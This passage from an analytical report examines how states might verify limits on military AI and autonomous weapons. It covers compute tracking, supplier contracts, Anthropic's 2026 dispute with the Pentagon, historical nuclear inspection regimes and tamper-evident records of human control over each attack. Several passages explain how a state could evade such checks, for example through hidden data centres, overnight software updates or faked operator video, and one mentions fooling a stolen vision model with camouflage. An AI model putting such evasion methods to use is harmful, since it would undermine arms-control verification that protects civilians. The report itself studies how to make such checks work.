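| Site visits | Whether the registered chips are there | In use, but slow and expensive |
| Timed replies | Roughly where a chip is | Feasible within about a year |
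| Billing and power records | Whether a site is running large AI jobs | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Hidden sites and false declarations | Nearly ready, but results are uncertain |
| Traffic monitors and on-site sensors | Whether declared jobs explain all the work | Needs research |
| Metering inside the chip | How much computing each chip has done | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 more to spread |

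Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. For example, Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its own operations, but the counters were designed for debugging, and an owner could probably falsify them. Ansari argues that governance hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces. Nuclear inspectors already use seals that work this way. Checking an operator's results by rerunning its jobs is also difficult, because chips working in parallel don't always add numbers in the same order, so even an honest operator's results may not match exactly.

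Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to deal with every technical obstacle they identified, and think states could eventually have six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside the chips, two use devices attached to them, and three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and spying. If each layer independently had a 30% chance of catching a violation, the six together would have an 88% chance. But the layers may not fail independently, since a government that can intimidate whistleblowers can also coach the staff whom inspectors interview. Nobody has yet built many of the technical methods or seriously tried to defeat them, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round them until more research is done.

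Hidden data centres are probably the weakest point of an inspection system. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could control known sites and new chips even with a low compute threshold, but that hidden sites would become too hard to find. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, but has identified the facilities that house only about 15% of the total. It looked for the largest sites using public sources, so intelligence agencies could presumably find more. Still, if half a million chips had no known owner, they could fill 50 data centres with 10,000 chips each, the size of the one in the example.

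Koopmanschap and Barten do not discuss whether governments would agree to any of this. A company might let inspectors into a commercial data centre under strict rules, much as chemical companies accepted inspections, but an army is much less likely to let them into the one where it stores its targeting data.

### Systems too small for compute verification

Compute verification is feasible because training a leading model takes thousands of chips running for months. Baker and colleagues deliberately exclude smaller activities from their proposal, and Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. But the software that lets a drone attack on its own can be far smaller than anything these proposals cover.

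Suppose an engineer trains a vision model to recognise military vehicles, using one advanced chip for 100 hours. That takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1/70,000 of the EU threshold. The 700,000 unexplained chip-hours in the earlier example could train 7,000 such models. The engineer could also avoid registered chips entirely by using a few gaming computers and waiting longer.

The finished model runs on the drone's own processor and might take up less memory than a short video. Similar processors are used in security cameras and farm robots, so a register of them would fill up with harmless devices. If each drone's processor draws ten watts, it would take a million drones to use as much power as the 10-megawatt data centre that a satellite can reliably detect.

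Armies can also use large models without being noticed, because running a model takes much less computing than training it. A language model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion operations to process each word or word fragment. American and Israeli forces reportedly struck roughly 2,000 targets in the first four days of the war with Iran. If the model processed 100,000 words or fragments for each of 2,000 targets, it would need 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. One chip could do that in little more than a day, although in practice several would probably share the work. Inspectors could therefore know exactly how a company trained its model and still miss an army using it to choose targets.

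### Legal requirements for suppliers

Even a small program has a developer, whose choices can affect whether an army is able to use it lawfully. In the earlier example of a program looking for drone workshops among 10,000 buildings, 495 of the 585 buildings it listed were ordinary ones. Suppose the developer raises the score a building needs to be listed, so that the program catches 70 of the 100 workshops instead of 90 but flags only 0.5% of ordinary buildings instead of 5%. The list shrinks to about 120 entries, of which about 41% are ordinary buildings instead of 85%. An officer still can't bomb a building just because it's on the list, but has time to check each entry more carefully.

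An army could write such requirements into its contracts. It might require the software to show the age of the record behind each target, which could have helped at the school in Minab, and to keep an audit log of what the officer saw before approving a strike. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, argue that Britain's Ministry of Defence should tell companies early what the law requires. Companies start much of Britain's military AI development on their own initiative and have no legal duty to make their products compatible with humanitarian law. If the ministry's lawyers don't see a product until it is finished, the ministry may have to choose between an expensive redesign and a weapon that might be unlawful. Yet the ministry's main guidance on military AI has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law.

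Designing systems to comply with the law has limits, and Bruun and Goussac, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), warn states against relying too heavily on industry. They doubt that companies know enough humanitarian law, and note that it is largely absent from the websites and recruitment pages of firms such as Palantir, Anduril, Anthropic and Lockheed Martin. This is weak evidence, because a company can employ good lawyers without advertising them. Their other points are stronger. A system that works lawfully in a desert tank battle may be unlawful to use in a crowded city, and no designer can determine that in advance. The legal duty also falls mainly on states, so an army can't excuse an unlawful strike by citing the supplier's assurances.

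Bruun and Goussac still want states to work with industry. They recommend that states test products independently, conduct their own legal reviews and require suppliers to disclose whatever bears on humanitarian law. This is sensible advice for a government that wants to comply, but it is less help against one that doesn't, because that government writes the contract that is supposed to restrain its own conduct.

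### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can also set limits that its government never asked for. In 2026 the American company Anthropic, which makes Claude, refused to drop two such limits, and the US defence department tried to cut it off from military work. Court documents describe what followed in unusual detail.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not at first treat these limits as a security problem. It granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200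 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security. Alternatively, the Pentagon might treat the company as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

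Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and signed a formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

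The two limits were only promises by the customer. The court found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically, could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down a model once the military had it. The military's version of Claude assigned risk scores to requests, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. If a unit had used Claude to run an attack drone, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a leak.

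Michael's memorandum recommending the designation also complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active military operations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts press reports, which Anthropic put into the court record, that the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. A supplier that can't see how a customer uses its product has to ask, so a government that punishes suppliers for asking removes one of the few checks they have.

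The Pentagon also had a reasonable worry. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to wait for a company's permission in the middle of an attack. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues more broadly that officials accountable to the president and the public must decide how the country fights. This is a strong objection to a company approving individual operations, but a weaker one to limits that a government knows about before it signs a contract, because the government can buy from another company. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

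Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. It also ruled that Anthropic did not fit the first law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage or similar subversion by an adversary.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the second law, which dates from 2018. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, held that the law covers manipulation of a product by "any person", even with "noble intentions". The judges accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and reasoned that the Pentagon could not keep using old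 versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has overturned similar panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

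Even if Anthropic won completely in court, the Pentagon would not have to keep to its limits. The California judge ruled for the company on nearly everything but accepted that the Pentagon is "free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Winning would protect a supplier from punishment for refusing, but the government could still buy a similar product without the limits. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns.

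A supplier's refusal would matter more if all the leading companies set the same limits. The appeals court's decision makes that less likely, because a company that sets limits now risks losing its military business and perhaps more. An army could also get around a refusal by downloading a model whose developer has published the weights, or by training its own, which would be easy for a small drone. Suppliers therefore have more power over large models, which few companies can make, than over the cheap vision software that autonomous drones need.

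The two limits also went beyond humanitarian law, which does not expressly require a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon wanted its own lawyers to decide what the law allows, with no further restrictions from a company. It was not asking for permission to break the law. A supplier trying to hold an army to humanitarian law itself would have an even harder task than Anthropic did, because it would need to know who was in a building and what the commander expected to happen.

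The best argument for involving suppliers may be that they reveal information. The dispute made internal memoranda and emails public, and showed outsiders what the Pentagon would and would not accept in a contract. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor, which suggests that some of the people who build these systems would object if they saw the systems misused. Baker and colleagues count such people among the few checks that need no new technology. But staff can report only what they see, and Anthropic's staff could see very little.

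Legislators can demand information that a supplier can't. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that Congress requires the defence secretary to report to it every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The secretary must also notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the department's directive on such weapons. These duties apply whichever company wins the contract, but a country at war with the United States would have no right to read the reports.

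## Inspecting weapons before they are used

A foreign rival with no access to the Pentagon's reports to Congress could ask to inspect the weapons themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to such inspections in 1987, when each had thousands of nuclear warheads ready to use against the other. Whether states could do the same for autonomous weapons depends on how much an inspection has to prove, what secrets it would expose, and whether an inspector can measure any difference between a permitted weapon and a forbidden one.

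### How much verification is enough

No inspection system catches every breach, so governments have to decide which breaches matter. *FMCT Verification* (Ford, 2009) quotes the best-known answer, from the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze. He said that if the other side broke a treaty "in any militarily significant way", the United States had to be able to find out in time to respond and deny it any benefit from the breach. James Baker, secretary of state under the first President Bush, added that verification should reveal patterns of small violations. American officials in the 1970s had asked only for "adequate" verification. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, the Reagan administration replaced this with a stricter standard, "effective" verification, which relied more on visits to the other side's territory.

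A standard that treats every breach as equally serious can damage a treaty. In *Verification: How Much Is Enough?*, a book from the mid-1980s, SIPRI argues that a system built to catch every violation produces a stream of ambiguous findings and suspicions. Three American presidents had reported that the Soviet Union was complying well with the SALT agreements on long-range missiles, but Reagan's administration rejected the agreements on the same evidence. The book concludes that the only workable standard is to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond.

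Whether a violation is significant depends on who is cheating. Ford estimated in 2009 that China had 200 to 300 nuclear weapons, so secret material for another 30 would not have upset the strategic balance. Material for one or two would matter a great deal in a country with none.

Inspection also works less well when a state can cheat quickly. Suppose a state needs 50 banned missiles to gain a real advantage and builds two a month, so the build-up takes 25 months. If its rival needs six months to respond, it must discover the programme within the first 19. With a 10% chance of discovery each month, it has about an 86% chance of doing so. But if an army could turn 10,000 remotely piloted drones into autonomous ones with an overnight software update, the same rate of discovery would give the rival only about a 0.35% chance of finding out before the update is finished.

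The army would have to test the autonomous mode first, which gives its rival more time. SIPRI recommended banning tests of weapons that are hard to monitor once armies have them, and thought such a ban would have worked in the 1960s for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Those missile tests took place in the open sky, but an army can test drone software in a simulator.

Military significance is also a poor measure for humanitarian law. A single autonomous drone that mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier could kill 30 children without changing the military balance. Inspections that are adequate by Nitze's standard could reassure a rival government but do little to protect civilians.

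### What inspectors might learn

The access a state gives inspectors to prove it is complying can also help its enemy defeat it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons.

In their model, one state can arm in secret while another watches. Leaving out a small discount for future gains, an agreement without inspectors can hold if

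[s + t(1 − s)]R ≥ sG − k

Here s is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and t is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. R is the largest reward the other side can offer for complying. G is what the cheat gains by arming successfully, compared with what it would get if the agreement collapsed, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, because in the model a successful effort becomes obvious to everyone.

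With s = 0.1, R = 10, G = 60 and k = 1, the agreement holds only if t is at least 0.44. If spies and satellites would detect 20% of efforts to cheat, the two states need inspectors. But inspectors may also learn where the host's defences are weak, and if they learn enough, their own government may gain more by attacking than by keeping the agreement. Sometimes no level of access is both high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe, so the states reach no agreement even if both would prefer one to an arms race.

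Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily detect it. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, and Britain refused to admit them. It had let its stocks of war material run down and did not want France to discover how little its promises of protection were worth.

In Iraq, the trade-off contributed to a war. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed UN inspectors at presidential palaces and at the security office that guarded him. According to Coe and Vaynman, it did this because American intelligence had penetrated earlier inspection teams while trying to overthrow the regime. Officials in Washington took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which Iraq did not have. Such cases cannot show how many agreements would have failed anyway for other reasons, but records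 of what officials said at the time make it hard to dismiss fear of exposure as a cause.

Armies have at least as much reason to hide targeting software. An enemy with a copy of a drone's vision model could use it to design camouflage that the model mistakes for something harmless. Researchers have demonstrated this kind of attack on image-recognition systems since the 2010s. A list of proposed targets would show the enemy which of its positions the army had found. An army that turns inspectors away may therefore have nothing unlawful to hide, but its rival could easily conclude that it does, as Washington did about Iraq.

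Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust it. The inspection teams in Iraq worked for the United Nations, but the CIA still infiltrated them.

### Why some technologies are harder to inspect

Some technologies are easier to inspect than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons. They assessed how easily an outsider can tell each technology's military use from its civilian use, and how widely armies and industry use it. Inspectors need more access when the two uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

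| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements with few obstacles to checking | Warships: agreements that relied on spying or limited access |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones since 2006, cyber weapons: no agreements |

A technology can move from one group to another. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and nuclear missiles with the same boosters from the same sites. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, it demanded inspections of both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos that looked nothing like a space centre, and the two countries agreed limits without inspectors. Anti-satellite weapons, by contrast, became harder to distinguish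 from other spacecraft. As spacecraft became able to dock with one another, a vehicle that could repair a satellite could also wreck one, and talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989.

Vaynman and Volpe call the worst combination, wide use and similar appearance, a "dead zone". Of the five technologies they place there, only biotechnology has an arms control agreement, and that agreement has no inspectors. They expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, and conclude that attempts to control it will face insurmountable challenges.

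This argument is persuasive about AI in general, although it extrapolates from 24 technologies that don't include AI. The problem is in one respect worse for autonomous weapons, because inspectors have to tell apart two military drones with the same hardware, rather than a military drone and a civilian one. But a treaty could cover just one component of one kind of weapon, and American and Soviet negotiators solved a similar problem by narrowing the question this way.

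### Two missiles that looked alike

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The Soviet Union had to destroy its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, which had a range of 10,500 km. Both travelled on mobile launchers, and the SS-25 sat in a sealed canister that could have hidden an SS-20. The Soviet Union also planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, where the United States could not have used satellites to tell which missile a canister held.

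American negotiators noticed that the SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 only one. Warheads emit neutrons, which pass through a canister wall. An official history, republished as the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, describes the procedure:

1. In the summer of 1989, an American team visited one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base and recorded the neutrons from each missile as a benchmark. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings.
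2. At later inspections, the team measured the outside of each canister while the escorts watched.
3. If a reading was within 50% of the benchmark, the missile passed.
4. If it was not, the Soviet side had to open the canister.
5. Whatever the readings, the team could choose one canister at random and have it opened.

Three similar warheads should emit roughly three times as many neutrons as one, so the wide tolerance could accommodate measurement errors without letting an SS-20 pass. The detector revealed almost nothing else about the missile. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, the neutron measurement was the treaty's only check on the nuclear parts of the weapons.

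The treaty also had to stop the Soviet Union from making new SS-20s at its factory in Votkinsk, which had assembled both missiles. As in the chemical weapons talks, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then backed away to protect its own secrets and settled for a permanent team at the factory gate. An X-ray scanner there measured the second stage of missiles in passing railcars, according to another part of the Federation of American Scientists' history. In early 1990, Soviet officials objected to the scanner, and the two sides agreed on technical changes that did not reduce what it could measure.

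Inspectors could rely on these measurements because a team reached a base within nine hours of naming it, which was too little time to swap a regiment's missiles. But nine hours would be more than enough to reload the software on a drone.

The treaty later failed because the United States found no response to an alleged Russian violation that made Russia back down. American monitoring at Votkinsk had ended on 31 May 2001, according to DTRA, the Pentagon agency then responsible for it. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the ban with a new cruise missile, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017) recounts. Russia denied it and said in December 2018 that it did not intend to let American inspectors look at the missile, The Moscow Times (2018) reported. The United States left the treaty in 2019,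 years after American intelligence had detected the alleged breach. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* calls responses to violations "probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes".

### Looking for a software equivalent

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) use the neutron detector as their model for inspection and find nothing comparable for AI. An equivalent test for an autonomous weapon would have to distinguish the permitted version from the forbidden one, reveal little else, and stay valid until the next inspection. Researchers can study the inner workings of a neural network, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

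Cryptography might meet part of the need. With a zero-knowledge proof, an army could show that a secret program gives a certain output for a certain input without revealing the program. Inspectors might use such proofs to confirm that the program does not fire without an operator's code, at least on the inputs they try. They would still have to establish that the army's drones run only that program.

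The closest physical equivalent may be a simple arming circuit. The warhead could explode only after a separate chip received a code from the operator, and the drone's main computer would have no wire to the detonator. An inspector could understand this circuit without seeing the vision software, and replacing it in thousands of drones would take time. But the inspector could not tell from the circuit whether a person sent the code, because the army could automate the operator's console or load the codes before launch.

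### How often states have accepted inspection

States have rarely accepted intrusive inspection, and did so mostly in the 1990s. The 128 agreements that Wan and colleagues reviewed fall into four levels of oversight: inspection by others, reports that nobody checks, consultation, and no oversight, which accounts for nearly 40%. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. These figures count each agreement once, so a local pact between neighbours has the same weight as a treaty on nuclear weapons.

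The study came out of a research workshop that Uppsala University held in April 2026. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues at the same workshop, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for strength of verification. START I, the 1991 American-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest, at 58.69, followed by its successor New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82, although biological weapons can be as deadly as many nuclear ones.

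The scores combine six features, and the authors chose the weights. They gave the most weight, 2.0 each, to the number of verification methods and the depth of access, and 1.5 each to automatic inspections and coverage of a weapon's whole life cycle. The independence of the inspectors counts for less. If it counted for more, treaties under which rivals inspect each other would presumably score lower relative to those with an international inspectorate. The scores also measure what a treaty provides for, not how much cheating has been caught under it. They can distinguish START I from the Biological Weapons Convention, but the gap of less than two points between START I and New START means little.

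A better test is whether inspectors missed anything important. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear systems, including those of the INF Treaty and both START treaties, though undetected cheating would not appear in that record. Weaker systems did fail, most notably in Iraq before 1991, where inspectors visited declared nuclear sites while the government worked towards a bomb at undeclared ones. Baker also found that every strong system grew out of a weaker one, which supports starting with modest inspections of military AI.

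*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues on the third Uppsala team, counted 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases. In treaties with more members, they did so only about half the time and otherwise left the work to an international body. Such bodies were also responsible for nine of the 13 provisions for checking a suspected violation. Thirteen is a small sample, and states may never use the rights that treaties give them. Still, precedent suggests that if the United States and China agreed to inspections of their autonomous weapons, each would send its own officers to inspect the other's. Those officers would work for the government with the most to gain from learning how to fool the drones they inspected.

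Researchers disagree about why the 1980s and 1990s produced so many inspections. Wan and colleagues credit mutual trust at a time when both sides felt vulnerable. In a 2026 book, Vaynman puts more weight on political upheaval. When a rival's politics become uncertain, Vaynman argues, states that once expected deception may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise fits this explanation well. If Vaynman is right, governments need not wait for trust before they negotiate inspections.

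### Two warnings from existing treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how a state can cheat on a ban that has no inspections. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty, joined it, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. Boris Yeltsin admitted this in 1992. From 1995, members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put defence and business secrets at risk. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off leads to the same objection.

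Fujimoto and Benz list the conditions that made verifying biological weapons bans hard: many companies and governments do the research, the skills have spread around the world, and most of the work has peaceful uses. All of these apply to military AI, and software is easier to copy than bacteria are to grow. Wan and colleagues therefore fear that many states will sign a treaty without anyone checking compliance.

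New START is a different warning, because politics ended its inspections even though the methods worked. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors again used neutron detectors, this time to confirm that objects were not nuclear, according to *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018). Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes. Inspections had still not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

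Nothing has replaced New START. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months ended, Kommersant reported that Moscow had offered to keep the old limits, that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that the two were not talking (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In September the Kremlin said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). Agreeing on that need falls far short of readmitting inspectors. These governments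 already know how to count missiles, and if they cannot agree to do that, they are unlikely to start by inspecting drone software.

### Proposals for autonomous weapons

Two Washington research centres published the most detailed proposals for inspecting AI weapons in 2021 and 2022, before small attack drones came to dominate the front line in Ukraine. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) suggests ways to examine the inside of a weapon, and *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (CNAS, 2022) also considers limits on what outsiders can see. The table shows what each kind of check could establish today.

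| Check | What it proves | How long the proof lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the part of the software that controls the weapon | Hidden software on board cannot fire it | Until the next update, possibly minutes |
| Finding no AI chip | A large, complex weapon probably cannot choose targets itself | Until someone changes the electronics, usually days or weeks |
| Finding a working remote link | A person could control the weapon, not that one does | As long as the link works, so perhaps not under jamming |
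| Counting or measuring the weapons | The army keeps a limit on numbers, range or payload | Months or years for ships and large aircraft, less for small drones |

Mittelsteadt proposes showing inspectors only the part of a drone's code that releases the weapon. They would then trace where its commands come from. If a command to fire can come from software that the army keeps closed, inspectors must assume that an AI system might send it. The drone passes if every command has to go through a short, readable program that accepts orders only from the operator.

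This would work best on a large drone that launches missiles. A small one-way attack drone has no separate trigger, because it attacks by flying into its target, so inspectors would have to examine the steering software as well. Mittelsteadt also expects armies to keep the drone's operating system closed. But an operating system can usually alter other programs on the same computer, including the one inspectors can read, so the weapon controls would need their own chip. Inspectors would also have to visit the ground station, since a program there could send orders in the operator's place.

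To detect changes to the code after an inspection, Mittelsteadt suggests recording a hash of it and comparing it at the next visit, or fitting a device that broadcasts the hash regularly. An army might accept such a device on drones in storage, but it is unlikely to send drones into battle with transmitters that report to the enemy. Inspectors could instead seal the port through which technicians load software, but an army at war has to update its drones constantly to cope with new jamming, so it would soon have good reason to break every seal.

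**AI chips.** In 2021 Mittelsteadt hoped that inspectors could recognise an AI weapon by its specialised chips, citing a forecast that such chips would make up 70% of those in AI systems within five years. Since then, AI circuits have become ordinary parts of phone and camera processors, and many piloted drones carry them too, so finding one is little evidence of an AI weapon. The absence of such chips is better evidence that a large aircraft lacks AI than that a small drone does, because a small drone may manage with a standard processor, as Mittelsteadt accepts. Chip inspections do stay valid longer than software checks, because hardware takes longer to change. If a technician needs 20 minutes to replace a circuit board, refitting 10,000 drones would keep 42 people busy for two working weeks, and others might notice the work.

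**Remote links.** Inspectors could quite reliably enforce a ban on drones that recognise targets but cannot receive orders. A working radio is much weaker evidence of human control, because the drone may still have an autonomous mode. Since these proposals were made, Russian and Ukrainian forces have begun flying many drones that trail an optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot disrupt. This may help inspectors, because a heavy spool of fibre is good evidence that an army intends a person to control the drone. However, the fibre limits the drone's range and doesn't rule out software that takes over if it snaps.

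**Visible limits.** CNAS points out that states could regulate size, range or payload and ignore the software. If they feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, including remotely piloted ones. The INF Treaty similarly banned missiles by range, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. A ban on small armed drones has become much less realistic since 2022. Ukraine alone now makes millions a year, and neither it nor Russia would give up one of its main weapons to prevent one particular use of it.

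Limits on numbers are more promising for uncrewed warships and large combat aircraft, because these take months or years to build and satellites can often count them. An agreement might cap the missile tubes on uncrewed ships, as the naval treaties of the 1920s capped the guns on battleships. Rivals could check the cap without boarding the ships, so neither side would have to expose its software. They would also have time to respond to a breach, as Nitze's standard requires.

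A payload limit could protect civilians even if nobody knew which drones were autonomous. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the explosive's weight. Cutting a warhead from 50 kg to 5 kg would therefore shrink that distance by about 54% and the damaged area by about 78%. Armies could fit heavier warheads later, so the treaty would have to limit how much a drone can lift. Commanders might also respond by sending more drones.

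Another way around the problem is to regulate what weapons do rather than what they are, as CNAS and Vaynman and Volpe both suggest. For instance, states could agree on how close an uncrewed warship may come to another country's ships, and any crew with radar could check whether it kept its distance. Such rules avoid most of the difficulties of inspecting software, but as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

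## Checking human control after an attack

If states can respond to a violation only after an attack, they could also wait until then to check whether a person controlled the weapon. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to do this. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars that campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons.

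Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, accepts that inspectors cannot show in advance that a drone's software lacks an autonomous mode, and suggests that a treaty instead require an accountable person to decide on each attack. An army that obeys this rule produces evidence with each attack, because somebody sits at a console, looks at a picture and gives a command. The army then has to prove that this happened, which is easier than proving that a hidden program doesn't exist.

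### What the army records

Suppose an operator uses a large drone to fire a missile at a truck. Under the original scheme, with some later details from Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, the check would work like this:

1. The control station saves the video and other data that the operator saw, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. A second camera films the operator's hands on the controls. The record runs from just before the operator selects the truck until shortly after the command to fire.
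2. A tamper-proof device at the console calculates a hash of this record and stores it with the time, say 14:03:07. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box", because its design is public.
3. A glass box on the drone detects the launch and stores the time, 14:03:08, with a hash of the drone's own data.
4. The console sends its hash to the drone, which stores that too. This shows that the two were in contact.
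5. Inspectors from an international organisation visit from time to time, check that the boxes work and copy the hashes and times. The army keeps the records.
6. Months later, though probably not much more than a year, the inspectors ask for the records of selected attacks. They calculate the hashes again and see whether they match.

If the console recorded the command after the launch, the command could not have caused it. Even if the command came first, a program could have sent it from the console, so the army films the operator's hands. The scheme exempts some defences against incoming missiles and shells, such as the American Phalanx gun, because people react too slowly to operate them.

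The hash stops the army from rewriting the record undetected. SHA-256, a standard method, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. If inspectors hold the first hash and the army hands them a file that produces the second, they know the file has changed, even if only by a single letter. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, so a forger has no realistic chance of finding a different video that produces the same hash.

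Inspectors also can't work backwards from a hash to the video. If the record contained only the word "approved" or "rejected", they could hash both words and see which one matched, but a video has far too much detail for anyone to guess.

Gubrud and Altmann therefore expect that a spy who stole the inspectors' database would get only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the hashes, but the spy could still read the times stored with them. If those times showed 40 attacks from one console on a Tuesday night after a quiet month, an enemy would learn something about the unit that uses it. Inspectors could collect the data later, when it would be less useful to a spy, but that would give the army longer to tamper with the boxes.

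A hash also can't show that the original record was true. An army could feed the glass box a fake video of an operator at work, and AI now makes such videos easy to produce. Inspectors would have to make sure that the camera is wired directly to the box and points at the real console.

### How many records inspectors need

Gubrud suggests that inspectors might request records when they have a particular suspicion, and also check a quota of attacks at random. Suppose an army carries out 10,000 attacks with remotely operated weapons in a year, and inspectors randomly choose 5% of them, or 500. Each unlawful attack has a 95% chance of not being selected. If there were 20 unlawful attacks, the chance of selecting none of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the inspectors have about a 64% chance of selecting at least one. That chance would be about 95% if there were 60 unlawful attacks, and 5% if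 there were only one.

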